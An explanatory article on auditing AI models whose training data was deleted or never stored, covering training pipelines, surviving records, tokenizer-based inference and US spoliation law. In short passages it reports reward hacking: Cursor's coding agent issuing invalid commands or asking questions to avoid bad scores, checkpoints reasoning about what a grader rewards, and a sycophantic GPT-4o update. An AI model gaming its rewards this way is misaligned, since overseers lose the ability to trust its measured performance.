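# Auditing an AI model whose training data was never kept

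## How a model can end up with no training dataset, and what an audit must then establish

An AI model is a computer program whose behavior depends on numbers called weights. Developers train it by running many examples, called the training data, through it and adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to improve its outputs. The training data is a natural place to start an audit, whether the auditor works for a regulator, a court or the developer. An auditor can search it for a copyrighted book, tally the ways it describes a group of people, or look for the examples that led to a harmful behavior.

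Some models have no stored training dataset. The developer may have trained on a stream of data without saving it, left the data on users' phones, had the model generate it during training, or deleted it afterwards. Non-retention means keeping no stored copy of the training data after training, whether by design or by later deletion. The model works just as well without the data. The law firm Sidley's *Legal Implications in AI Development and Deployment* compares training data to a textbook, which students no longer need at hand once they have read it. But auditors often want to see the training data. When it's gone, whether a developer can still answer for the model depends on what else exists and what the audit has to establish.

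### How training turns data into weights

Language models usually go through several kinds of training. In pretraining, the model predicts the next word across a vast body of text. Fine-tuning continues this training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as good answers to customers' questions. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own attempts rather than copying supplied answers. A scoring rule called the reward grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

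The arithmetic is similar in all three. For each example in a batch of B, the software computes a gradient g, a list with one entry per weight showing how a change in that weight would raise or lower the error. Then it takes a small step of size η against the average:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B) / B

In the simplest form of RL, each attempt's score also multiplies its gradient, so the "data" consists of prompts, attempts and scores together.

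Only the average over each batch reaches the weights. Many different batches could have produced the same average, and thousands of later training steps change the weights further, so nobody can work backwards from them to a list of examples. The weights often couldn't hold such a list anyway. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the small models behind Gboard, Google's phone keyboard. The largest model had about 6.4 million weights, while the largest population of phones available for training was about 16.6 million, which is less than one weight per phone.

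Recognizable pieces of the training data can still survive in the model. Amazon Web Services' *Encryption of custom models* warns customers that a fine-tuned model can replay some of its fine-tuning data. But the replayed text comes without a source or date, and a model's failure to reproduce a passage doesn't show that the passage was absent from the data.

### Learning from live activity

Streaming, or online, training updates a model on data as it arrives, without first storing it as a dataset. Companies have a strong commercial reason to train recommendation systems this way, because users' tastes shift quickly. *Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes such a system at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. In a week-long live test on an advertising model, online training beat conventional training by 14 to 18 percent on the paper's measure of ranking quality.

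Monolith logs users' actions in one queue and the features that describe each request in another. A program matches the two and writes training examples to a third queue, which the training machines read directly. Every minute or so, the system pushes the changed weights to the machines that serve users. It saves a full checkpoint, a copy of the weights at one moment, only once a day.

This system still stores its training examples, because a second program copies them into long-term storage so that engineers can retrain on historical data when they change the model's design. Liu and colleagues give no retention period for the queue or the stored copies. An auditor who hears that a model "learns from a stream" should therefore ask whether anything else reads from that stream.

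Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, runs a slower loop. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that the company first used the technique on Tab, its code-completion model, and then on Composer, its coding agent. Each cycle takes about five hours. In that time, Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights, runs a set of tests and releases the result. Speed matters because the method works best on data produced by the current version of the model. Old sessions lose much of their value for this kind of training within hours, which removes one reason to keep them. Jackson and colleagues do not say whether Cursor keeps them.

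Ephemeral learning, one of Google's methods for training speech recognition, is probably the clearest example of training on streamed data without storing it. While a server converts someone's speech to text, a training algorithm learns from the same audio in the server's short-term memory. The audio disappears within minutes, and Google says that no person can access it and no server stores it.

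### Data on users' phones

Federated learning trains one shared model across many devices without pooling their data in readable form. In the 2023 Gboard design, the server sent the current model to at least 6,500 phones per round. Each phone trained on its owner's typing, capped the size of the change to the weights, and returned only that change. The server averaged the changes and added random noise, a technique called differential privacy that limits how much the model can depend on any one user. Xu and colleagues also used secure aggregation for two of their more than twenty models. This cryptographic protocol shows the server only the sum of the phones' changes.

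Suliman and Leith (2022), in *Two Models are Better than One*, attacked federated training of Gboard's next-word model and recovered with high accuracy the words a user had typed, and often the sentences too. A saved update from a single phone can therefore be close to a copy of that phone's training data, which is why a privacy-minded design avoids saving one.

Some of Gboard's training data now leaves the phone, unlike in the usual description of federated learning. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system, already in production, in which phones upload the training data in encrypted form. The data is decrypted only inside trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a server that its operator cannot look into (though current versions have known weaknesses). A key service releases the keys only to programs that a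 published policy names in advance. For a Japanese model, Google collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and trained on all of them. The keys expire after a set time. If they last 30 days, as in the paper's example, a run that starts six days after collection begins has 24 days to finish. The paper describes enforcement of the time limit as "best-effort".

Google's public explanation, *Learn how Gboard gets better*, fits the older design better. It tells users that federated learning does not send the text they type to Google.

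The newer system is in some ways better for an auditor. Its training program is public, so an outsider can check what the program was allowed to do with the data. Under the older system, phone owners had no way to verify what ran on Google's servers. The data is still no more readable than before, and some settings that the operator loads at run time remain private.

### Episodes the model generates itself

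In much of reinforcement learning, no dataset exists before training starts. Most of Composer's training, for instance, takes place in simulated coding environments. The model attempts a task, perhaps through a long series of commands, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. After an update, according to AI Engineer, the new weights go back to the server that produces the next rollouts. Each batch therefore depends on the weights that generated it. Regenerating a lost batch exactly would require the checkpoint that produced it, the prompts, the simulated environment and the random choices made along the way.

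Whether developers save rollouts is a matter of policy. *Secure Training* describes the options at Fireworks, a company that rents out training infrastructure. In its managed service for reinforcement fine-tuning, Fireworks deletes rollouts if the customer asks. With its Training API, customers keep their data and send only batches of tokens, which Fireworks processes for a single update and does not retain as a dataset. In both cases, Fireworks keeps checkpoints and logs for 30 days unless the customer asks for earlier deletion.

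OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) shows how useful saved rollouts can be. The company's models had started to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. A "Nerdy" personality setting accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. OpenAI compared rollouts with and without the creature words, and found that the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to those with the words in 76.2% of the datasets it audited. It also searched the fine-tuning data for a later model, GPT-5.5, and found many more examples containing creature words. Without the saved rollouts, OpenAI could probably have generated new ones and scored them with the same reward, provided it still had the reward, but if the fine-tuning data had been lost, nothing could have replaced the search.

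### Datasets deleted after use

In the remaining route, which is the simplest, someone deletes the dataset after training. Amazon Bedrock, a service for customizing models, stores none of the customer's training data once a fine-tuning job completes. What remains includes the model and a record of training metrics, which is kept in the customer's own storage, according to AWS's *Analyze the results of a model customization job*. Oracle also promises, in *Data Handling in Generative AI*, to delete training data from its machines as soon as the job ends. These promises cover only the provider's copy. The customer may well have the original, so an auditor can ask both the provider and the customer.

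Developers also delete their own data. OpenAI, for example, deleted datasets of books that later became an issue in litigation. Privacy requests also lead companies to erase source data while keeping the model, a practice Kota defends in *Why erasure requests don't require model retraining*.

| System | Where the training data is, and for how long | What can outlast it |
|---|---|---|
| Monolith | Queues and long-term storage; no stated period | Daily checkpoints |
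| Cursor's real-time RL | Cursor's data pipeline; no stated period | Released checkpoints, test results |
| Google's ephemeral learning | Server memory, a few minutes | The updated model |
| Gboard, 2023 design | Users' phones | The updated model |
| Gboard, 2026 design | Google's servers, encrypted, until the keys expire | Published training program, released checkpoints |
| Managed RL on Fireworks | Provider's storage, until the customer requests deletion | Checkpoints and logs, for 30 days |
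| Amazon Bedrock | Provider's systems, until the job ends | Customized model, training metrics |

### The lending assistant

In a hypothetical case, a lender runs a chat assistant that answers applicants' questions, asks them for documents and recommends to a loan officer whether to approve. The assistant began as a pretrained language model. Every hour, the lender's software updates the model's weights on the past hour's chats, rewarding those that end in a completed application, and then discards the chats. It saves a checkpoint each night.

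After about three months, the assistant starts asking applicants from one ethnic minority for extra documents more often, and recommending them for approval less often, than other applicants with similar finances. Nobody programmed it to do this, and it never asks about ethnicity, though names, addresses and turns of phrase give indirect signs of it. By day 90 the model has gone through 2,160 updates, and the chats used for those updates no longer exist.

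### Four questions for an audit

The question "What went wrong with the lending assistant?" contains several questions that need different evidence. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) treats several of them as separate technical problems: verifying what data a developer used, attributing behavior to data, evaluating a model, and verifying claims about systems that change over time. An audit that may end in court must also judge the conduct of the people involved.

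**Was a given item used?** The lack of a dataset affects this question more than the other three. An applicant who refused to let the lender train on her chat may suspect that it did so anyway. With the dataset, an auditor can search for the chat. A match answers the question, but a failed search does so only if someone can show that the dataset is complete. Without the dataset, the auditor must rely on business records or statistical tests of the model, and the answer will usually be a probability.

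**Did the data cause the behavior?** The direct way to find out is to retrain the lending assistant without certain chats and see whether it treats the minority differently. But even a complete archive would not allow a faithful rerun, because the assistant's replies shaped the chats it later learned from. A different update in week two would have led to different conversations in week three.

The cause of a model's behavior may also lie outside the examples it was trained on. Cursor initially discarded training examples in which Composer had issued an invalid command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so let it avoid a bad score. An auditor who searched the examples Cursor did train on would have found none of these commands. The rule for discarding examples caused the problem, and Cursor fixed it by counting invalid commands as failures.

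**Is the behavior unlawful or dangerous?** An auditor can answer this without the dataset, by submitting pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the recommendations, or by examining the lender's past decisions. But the auditor needs the right version of the model, and the version that turned someone down is probably gone, because the model changes 24 times a day and the lender saves only one checkpoint. The auditor can instead test the checkpoints from the nights before and after the decision. If both show the same disparity, the missing version very likely had it too. The same reasoning applies to a system like Monolith, which updates every minute or so and saves once a day, but with many more versions between checkpoints.

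**Did the developer take reasonable care?** The evidence is mostly in what people did, such as whether the lender tested each update for differences between groups before releasing it, who watched the approval rates, and how long they took to react. Cursor fits a round of tests into its five-hour cycle. A lender that updates its model hourly has less time to test, but it chose that schedule. The chats would help somewhat by showing what the lender could have noticed. The decision to discard them is also evidence, and an auditor can ask who made it, why, and whether anyone considered how the lender would later explain a refusal.

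## Finding the records that survive when the data does not

A training run produces many files besides its dataset, and people usually have reasons to keep them that are unrelated to an audit. Engineers save checkpoints to restart after a crash, accountants keep invoices, and version-control software keeps old code. The table lists what an auditor should request, with the most useful records first. The order assumes nobody yet knows what went wrong. In a dispute about a single website, the crawl lists would move to the top.

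| Record | What an auditor can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints and optimizer state | How the model behaved at each saved moment, and when a behavior appeared | Which examples caused the change |
| Training code and random seeds | The procedure, and the order in which the software drew examples | What the examples contained |
| Data-loader and filtering settings | Which sources the software read, in what proportions, and what it discarded | Whether the files matched their labels |
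| Crawl lists and dates | Which pages the developer fetched, and when | Whether a page got through the filters |
| Deduplication indexes | Whether a given document entered the pipeline | Whether it reached the model |
| Reward functions and grader prompts | What reinforcement learning encouraged | What the model learned from it |
| Sampled training episodes | What the model tried, and how it scored | Rare events outside the sample |
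| Loss curves | The length of the run, interruptions, abrupt shifts | What caused a shift |
| Licences and vendor invoices | What the developer bought, and when | Data it took without paying |
| Staff messages | What people knew, and why they made their choices | Anything nobody wrote down |
| Backups | Possibly the data itself | Often everything |

Backups are the last place to search because auditors usually find nothing there. But companies overwrite backups on a schedule, so an auditor should ask about them on the first day.

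The optimizer state is a set of running averages that the training software keeps to smooth its steps. With the default settings of Adam, the most common method, one average covers roughly the last ten batches and another roughly the last thousand. The saved state is therefore a blurred trace of recent data, and it normally includes a count of the steps taken. A deduplication index holds short fingerprints of documents, which the software compares to remove repeats. An auditor with a copy of a disputed book can compute its fingerprint and look for a match, although an edited copy may not match.

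In reinforcement learning, the reward code can matter more than any stored episode. Composer, Cursor's coding agent, learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because its reward function did not penalize it for code it never wrote. Jackson and colleagues noticed the falling rate of edits and changed the reward. An auditor with the reward code and a chart of edit rates could probably have made the same diagnosis without seeing any sessions.

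If software generates the training tasks during the run, the auditor needs that software too. To train Composer 2.5, for example, Cursor had an agent delete a feature from a working codebase, then rewarded the model for rebuilding it. If another language model does the scoring, its instructions (the grader prompt) are part of the reward. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several leading models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. An auditor who has the grader prompt can compare this reasoning with it. But a model can act on beliefs about the grader without writing them down, so a transcript that doesn't mention them is only weak evidence that the model has none.

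### Rebuilding the data from public sources

When a developer took its data from the public web, an auditor can try to collect it again. The nonprofit Common Crawl publishes dated snapshots of the web, including pages that have since disappeared. The auditor downloads the snapshots the developer used, applies the same filters, removes duplicates the same way and mixes the sources in the same proportions. Each step depends on a setting from the inventory.

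Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *RedPajama*, tried to rebuild the training data of LLaMA, Meta's 2023 language model, without the original settings. They worked from a published description that gave about a paragraph to each of seven sources. LLaMA's web data came from five Common Crawl snapshots made between 2017 and 2020, but the description did not name them. Weber and colleagues used one snapshot from each year from 2019 to 2023, so three of their five date from after the original period. They also had to build their own quality filter. They set its cutoff to make the web portion about as large as LLaMA's, so the similar size is not evidence that the content is similar.

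The team rebuilding LLaMA's training data first included Books3, a collection of books that LLaMA had used, and then took it down because of copyright problems. This is a serious weakness of rebuilt datasets in litigation, since the rebuilder may have to leave out the very material in dispute.

A 7-billion-parameter model trained on the rebuilt data scored 4.1 points below the LLaMA model of the same size on a standard set of tests. Weber and colleagues suspect two causes: differences in the data, and their older chips, which forced them to train with a less suitable number format. Because the chips may have contributed, the gap can't be used to measure how wrong the data was.

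An auditor can easily check whether a stand-in for the training data is at least the right kind of text by comparing the model's prediction error on it with the error on unrelated text. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) used CodeParrot, a public collection of code, in place of a model's unreleased Python data. The model's prediction error was 2.34 on CodeParrot and rose sharply on unrelated text. Another large collection of Python would probably have passed this check too.

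Fine-tuning data is harder to find again, because it is often private. Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, used the checkpoints from before and after fine-tuning to choose a substitute from public text. For each public passage x, they computed the step s(x) that training on it would produce. They then looked for a set of passages whose combined steps pointed from the old weights toward the new ones, that is, a set with a high value of

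(sum of s(x) over the chosen passages) · (weights after − weights before)

In one experiment, the fine-tuned model sorted news articles into four topics. Morris and colleagues chose 1,000 Wikipedia passages in this way and used the fine-tuned model to label them. A fresh model trained on these passages reached 80% accuracy, compared with about 65% for randomly chosen passages and 88% for the real data. Yet the chosen passages were only slightly closer to the real data than random ones were, at 1.07 against 1.11 on the paper's measure of distance. Such a substitute may be useful for experiments on what caused a behavior, but it is not evidence that a particular document was in the original data. The test was also an easy one, because the real datasets had only 10,000 short examples.

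### What a tokenizer reveals

The tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, is built from training data. Developers often publish it even when they keep the model closed, because customers pay by the token and want to estimate their bills.

Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding. The software starts with single bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in its training text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. The ordered list of merges therefore records which pair was most frequent at each step. GPT-4o's tokenizer merged a semicolon and a line break at step 52, a sign that its training text contained a lot of computer code.

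Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turned this into a way of estimating the whole mix. They took sample text for each category, such as a language, and counted the pairs in it after each merge. At every step, the pair that the tokenizer actually merged must have been at least as frequent in the full mix as any other pair:

sum of (share × count of the merged pair) ≥ sum of (share × count of any other pair)

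In a made-up case with two categories, English and code, "th" occurs 30 times in the English sample and 6 times in a code sample of equal size, while a semicolon followed by a line break occurs 0 times in English and 24 times in code. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first and English made up a share e of the data, then 24(1 − e) ≥ 30e + 6(1 − e), so English was at most 37.5% of the data. A real tokenizer gives a huge number of such constraints. Because the samples never match the original data exactly, Hayase and colleagues solve for the mix that violates the constraints least.

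On tokenizers with known training data, the typical error was about 0.02 percentage points for mixes of five languages and a little over 1 point for mixes of five kinds of English text, which share most of their vocabulary. The error also depends heavily on the sample text. With ten languages, using Wikipedia samples for a tokenizer trained on general web pages raised the typical error from about 0.02 points to 1.7.

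The method needs the merge list, which a developer can withhold because a model can run without it, as *Train It and Forget It* (2025) explains. But token numbers often follow the order of the merges. Zhang, Ren and colleagues used those numbers to estimate how common each token was in *Can Released LLM Vocabularies Support Token-Level Estimation of Hidden Corpora?* (2026). For SmolLM, whose data is public, their estimate of the data mix had a relative error of about 6%, compared with 9% for the method of Hayase and colleagues.

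Rare tokens can even point to a single website. *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (Tong, Du and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI's tokenizers contain the token "davidjl", which comes from a Reddit user's data. Common strings become tokens whichever sites the developer used, but a rare string may become one only if the data includes a particular site. Jain, Upman and Gowda (2026), in *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales*, built a test on this idea and tried it on 4,133 websites, half of which had been used to train the tokenizer. With a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, it caught 36.8% of the sites used while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. A positive result is worth following up, but the test misses too many sites for a negative one to mean much. The tester also has to know how the developer trained the tokenizer and have similar text for training comparison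 tokenizers.

All of these methods describe the tokenizer's training data, which may differ from the model's. Llama 3's tokenizer, for example, copies its first 100,000 merges from GPT-3.5's, so most of that tokenizer reflects choices made at OpenAI.

### Checking the records against each other

The developer wrote most of these records, so an auditor should check them against each other. For example, Weber and colleagues report training the 7-billion-parameter RedPajama model on 1.001 trillion tokens in batches of 4 million. That implies about 250,000 steps, and the loss curve, the last checkpoint and the optimizer's step count should all match that number.

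Next comes the computing power. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token:

6 × 7 billion × 1.001 trillion ≈ 4.2 × 10²² operations

A V100 can do at most about 125 trillion operations of this kind per second, so 3,072 of them would need at least 30 hours. Real runs reach only a fraction of that speed, and at a quarter of it the run would take about five days. If the computing bill covered ten hours, the claimed token count would be false. A bill for a month would be harder to interpret, because crashes, abandoned attempts and slow connections between chips also use up time. The calculation sets an upper limit on how much training took place, but a developer with something to hide is more likely to understate its data, so unexplained computing time is a reason to ask for the cluster's job logs, which list each run separately.

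The number of tokens processed also differs from the size of the dataset. The RedPajama dataset has 1.2 trillion tokens, so this model was not trained on at least a sixth of it. An auditor could identify the unused portion only from the data-loader settings and random seeds.

Records can disagree for innocent reasons. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of LLaMA's training data and web pages about 82%. Hayase and colleagues examined the tokenizer and inferred 23.1% books and 11.3% web pages. They suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different, book-heavy collection. An auditor could also check the reported mix by having the model generate text from an empty prompt and sorting the output by type. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025) found that the share of web-like text in such output closely tracked the share in the training data across models (a correlation of 0.916), though finer features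 of style matched less well.

One mismatch between a developer's account and a record is a reason to ask a question. A false account becomes the more likely explanation when several independent records contradict it in the same way. For example, a developer might deny using books when a vendor's invoice lists scanned novels, the filtering settings include a folder called "fiction", and the tokenizer has tokens for minor characters' names. Records held by outsiders, such as the vendor or the cloud provider, deserve the most weight because the developer can't rewrite them. The developer's own files can carry similar weight if the developer kept a cryptographic log that exposes later changes.

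### How OpenAI traced its goblins

OpenAI used several of these records to investigate its models' goblin metaphors. Logs of ordinary ChatGPT traffic first showed that use of the word "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. OpenAI then compared saved training outputs, which pointed to the reward for the "Nerdy" personality, but this did not explain why goblins also appeared in answers without that personality.

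OpenAI therefore tracked how often the words appeared over the course of training, with and without the Nerdy instructions. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion, which suggested that a habit rewarded in one setting had spread to the other. OpenAI thinks that fine-tuning a model on its own outputs can then reinforce such a habit. OpenAI also found mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons when it searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data.

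The explanation is convincing, though OpenAI doesn't report retraining a model without the reward to confirm it. OpenAI also found the cause only after GPT-5.5 had started training, and that model used the words even more than its predecessor.

In an earlier case, a developer could conclude much less from a list of changes. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage their anger and impulsive plans. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's "early assessment" was that together these changes had weakened the main reward signal. OpenAI could identify possible causes, but not how much each had contributed. Because it still had the previous version, the company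 could restore that version in about a day.

The most telling evidence on whether OpenAI took reasonable care was how it handled testers' feedback, not anything in the training data. Some expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its formal tests and a small trial with users had gone well, and later called that the wrong decision.

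### The lending assistant's records

The lender discarded its chats, but it should still have the original pretrained model, 90 nightly checkpoints, the update software and the reward code. An auditor should start with the backups, though, because they may contain some of the real chats. If the software held each hour's chats on a disk, and a nightly backup copied that disk, the backups could contain up to 90 of the 2,160 hours of chats. These would be a poor sample of the applicants because they would all be from the same time of night. Complaint files and applicants' screenshots may supply a few more chats.

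The checkpoints can show when the disparity began. If it persisted once it appeared, the auditor can test the middle checkpoint, discard the half of the period that doesn't contain the change, and repeat. Seven tests are enough to narrow 90 days to one day and its 24 updates. The auditor can then check the code history and staff messages for that day. A change to a filter would be an obvious lead, while a slow drift with no change to the software would point toward the chats or the reward.

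The reward code is worth reading closely because it may define "completed application" oddly. For example, the software might count an application as complete only once it can read an uploaded document, and it might often fail to read identity papers that are common in the minority group. The assistant would then earn more reward by asking those applicants for more documents. An auditor could find this flaw in the code without any chats, but would need further tests to show that it caused the disparity.

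The records may also help the applicant who refused to let the lender train on her chat. If the chat service counted 1,000 conversations on the day she applied, and 150 of those applicants had refused, the training log should show no more than 850 from that day. If it shows all 1,000, the lender ignored every refusal, including hers. A count of 850 would be consistent with the lender's account but wouldn't prove that her chat was left out.

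The public-data methods help little here, because no web crawl contains the lender's private chats and the tokenizer was built before the first of them.

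## Deciding whether the developer had a duty to keep the data

The lender discarded its applicants' chats every hour. If an applicant sues and wants the deletion held against the lender, an American court will look first at whether the lender had a duty to preserve the chats, because American courts don't object to deletion as such. The duty to preserve is a legal obligation to keep relevant evidence once a lawsuit is under way or reasonably expected. A party that breaches this duty by destroying evidence or failing to keep it commits what lawyers call spoliation.

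In US federal courts, Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs what a judge may do when a party loses electronic evidence. The current version, in effect since December 1, 2015, allows only limited remedies for carelessness but severe ones for deliberate destruction. It provides almost no remedy when a party stopped keeping the data long before the dispute began.

### The steps of Rule 37(e)

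A judge works through these questions in order:

1. Should the party have preserved the information, because it was in a lawsuit or had reason to expect one?
2. Is the information lost?
3. Did the party fail to take reasonable steps to preserve it?
4. Is it impossible to restore or replace the information through more discovery, the process in which the two sides obtain evidence from each other and from outsiders?
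5. Did the loss harm the other side's case, or did the party intend to deprive the other side of the information?

If the answer to any of the first four is no, the rule provides no remedy.

The first question matters most for a model with no dataset, because Rule 37(e) does not itself create a duty to keep data. According to *Rule 37(e)* (2015), an article in the journal *Judicature*, the drafters' official note says the rule does not apply to information lost before a duty to preserve it begins. Suppose a developer trains on a stream for two years, saves none of it, and has no reason to expect a lawsuit. If someone sues in the third year, the court can't use this rule to penalize the developer for failing to keep the data from the first two.

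When a lawsuit becomes foreseeable depends on the facts. One court required "something more than an equivocal statement of discontent", according to *Amended Rule 37(e)* (2017), a later *Judicature* article. A lawyer's letter threatening to sue would normally be enough. The duty also applies to the person who plans to sue, so an applicant who has decided to sue the lender must keep her own screenshots.

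The gap in the duty to keep data is narrower for a developer that deletes data because it fears a lawsuit. If an internal memo recommends deleting a collection of novels before the novelists find out, the memo is evidence that the developer foresaw litigation.

Deleted information may survive in other copies. In one case, a party had destroyed its backups of emergency-call recordings, but other copies remained and the court found no spoliation. By the same logic, when Amazon Bedrock deletes a customer's fine-tuning data at the end of a job, the data is not lost if the customer still has the original.

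A party can also be responsible for data that someone else holds. Courts generally ask whether the party controlled the data, and a contractual right to obtain it is enough. They have sanctioned a party that stopped paying an outside company to store its files, which the company then deleted. A developer that asked Fireworks to delete its rollouts during a lawsuit could hardly blame Fireworks for the loss. It would have a better argument that it wasn't responsible for text that never left its users' phones, provided it had no right to collect that text.

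The test for reasonable steps is objective, so good intentions don't help at this stage. Courts expect a party to suspend routine deletion and issue a "litigation hold", an instruction to staff to keep whatever may be relevant, but they don't expect perfection. They weigh the effort, including the cost of storage, against the importance of the case, and they expect more of a party with experience of litigation.

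Whether a substitute is equivalent enough to replace the lost data depends on what the evidence is for. A public dataset rebuilt from old web snapshots might be adequate in a dispute about how much medical text the model saw, but it would not be in a dispute about one novel. New rollouts from a saved checkpoint might show what a reward encouraged, but they can't show which attempts the developer trained on.

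### Careless loss and deliberate loss

If the loss harmed the other side's case, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice", even without proof of a bad motive. The judge can let the jury hear about the missing data, stop the party that lost it from offering certain evidence, or treat certain facts as established. In *Cahill v. Dart*, for example, the court barred testimony about what someone had seen in a missing stretch of video. But the drafters did not settle who has to prove the harm. That question could decide a dispute over a lost training dataset, since neither side can show what was in it.

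A judge may impose the harshest measures only after finding that the party intended to deprive its opponent of the information's use in the lawsuit. The judge may then infer that the missing evidence would have hurt the party that lost it (an adverse inference), or tell the jury that it may or must infer this. The judge may also dismiss the case or enter a default judgment, so that the party loses without a trial.

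A finding of intent depends on why someone deleted the data. Showing that they deleted it deliberately is not enough, and neither is showing gross negligence. Judges usually have to infer the reason from circumstances, and a routine deletion policy followed in good faith weighs against a finding of intent. A developer that has discarded its training stream since the day it launched is therefore in a much stronger position than one that started doing so a week after the first complaint.

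### When another law requires a company to keep the data

A statute or regulation may require a company to keep records even if no one is likely to sue. A regulator can enforce such a law directly. Its effect in a private lawsuit is less certain, because under Rule 37(e) judges decide case by case whether the company also owed that duty to the opposing party.

The 2015 *Judicature* article *Rule 37(e)* describes two ways in which breaking a record-keeping law can matter in a lawsuit. A company that knew of the law and normally obeyed it will have trouble explaining why it made an exception for the evidence in this case, which may support a finding of intent. And if the law exists to protect people like the plaintiff, a court may conclude that the company should have foreseen a lawsuit from one of them. For example, a law requiring lenders to keep credit records so that rejected applicants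 could challenge a refusal would exist to protect those applicants.

A company's own rules can also trigger a duty to keep data. In *CTB v. Hog Slat*, a company failed to issue a litigation hold that its internal policy required, and the court treated this failure as enough to trigger the duty. This may discourage developers from writing ambitious retention policies, because a developer that ignores its policy may end up worse off than one that has none.

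### Data that exists for only a few hours

A developer might also argue that data passing through a computer's memory was never "stored", so the rules on electronically stored information don't cover it. A federal court in California rejected a version of this argument in *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), as the law firm K&L Gates recounts in *Information Temporarily Stored in Computer's Random Access Memory*. The plaintiffs wanted server logs held only in RAM, the computer's working memory, for up to six hours. The defendants argued that "stored" meant stored for later retrieval.

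The court gave three reasons for disagreeing. Dictionaries define storing data as putting it in a memory unit, with no minimum period. The drafters of the discovery rules deliberately covered information in any medium from which someone can obtain it. And an appeals court had held, in a copyright case, that a program copied into RAM is stable enough to count as a copy. The court upheld an order requiring the defendants to start preserving the logs and then produce them.

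On this reasoning, the lender's chats count as stored information during the hour before the software discards them, as does the audio that Google's ephemeral learning holds for a few minutes. But *Bunnell* was about what a plaintiff can obtain, and the order applied to future data. It did not establish that the defendants should already have been saving their logs.

Outside groups that supported the defendants warned that the decision could have a devastating effect on the record-keeping obligations of businesses and individuals. The court answered that it was imposing no burden on anyone else. Its order covered one subset of data in one lawsuit, and it had first weighed the relevance of the logs, the burden of saving them and the lack of any other way to get the information. This answers the worry about a general duty to record everything, but not the complaint about how the court defined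 "stored". If everything in RAM counts as stored, the definition covers almost everything a computer does, and a company's only protection is the judge's view of the burden, which it can't know in advance. *Bunnell* is also a trial court's decision, so other courts are free to disagree.

In 2009, a federal court in New York went further in *Arista Records v. Usenet.com* and sanctioned a company for losing short-lived data. K&L Gates describes the case in *Rejecting Arguments Regarding "Transitory Nature" of Data and Server Limitations*. Record companies had sued a service that gave subscribers access to discussion groups full of pirated music, and they asked for the music files and for data on who had used them. The service said that new posts constantly pushed out old ones, and that its servers would crash if it tried to save everything.

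The court held that the duty to preserve arose, at the latest, when the record companies asked for this specific data. From then on, the service had to keep the data or at least negotiate in good faith about what it could produce. Instead, on the day its lawyer promised the usage data, the service shut off more than 900 music groups without saving that data. It had also set its servers to overwrite the music files faster. The service later produced some data of the same kind, which contradicted its claim that it couldn't save the data.

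The court ordered an adverse inference on several issues, awarded legal fees and barred the service from arguing that the record companies' statistics were unrepresentative of the period before the loss. It refused to decide the whole case on this ground. Although the decision predates the current Rule 37(e), such deliberate interference would probably also meet that rule's intent test. The same conclusion would not follow for a company that had merely left its normal settings running.

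The service proposed creating replacement data by switching some groups back on and measuring the new traffic. The court rejected this because many users had probably left after the shutdown, so the new data would understate the earlier piracy. This reasoning is especially relevant to models that learn from live activity. The lending assistant's chats from June can't replace its chats from March, because the assistant has changed in between.

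### The book datasets that OpenAI deleted

In its 2020 description of the language model GPT-3, OpenAI listed two collections called Books1 and Books2 among the training data and described them only as books from the internet. The writers now suing OpenAI and Microsoft (the Class Plaintiffs) say that both came from Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library. According to their *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to OpenAI's Objection to Discovery Order* (2025), OpenAI's staff called the collections LibGen1 and LibGen2. OpenAI deleted both in the summer of 2022, after consulting its own lawyers and an outside litigation firm. The writers sued in 2023. OpenAI says these are the only training datasets it has ever deleted.

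In March 2024, OpenAI told the writers that it had deleted the datasets "due to their non-use". The writers say OpenAI was still using them. When they tried to question a witness about the reasons for the deletion in January 2025, OpenAI claimed attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice. By the writers' count, OpenAI took five positions on privilege. It said in May 2025 that it was not claiming privilege over non-use, withdrew its earlier letters in June, and claimed in July that every reason was privileged. OpenAI replied in a December 2025 brief that it had consistently claimed privilege since the writers first asked.

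Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles the pretrial disputes, sided with the writers on November 24, 2025. According to the law firm Sterne Kessler's summary, she ruled that OpenAI had waived its privilege on three grounds: it had disclosed one of its supposedly privileged reasons for the deletion, had kept changing its position, and had put its state of mind at issue by denying that it infringed willfully. She ordered OpenAI to hand over its 2022 messages with in-house lawyers about the deletion, some of which she had already read. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Disclose Attorney Messages in Copyright Lawsuit* (2025) reported that she called them "likely probative of willfulness". But she declined to apply the crime-fraud exception, which removes the privilege from communications that further a crime or fraud.

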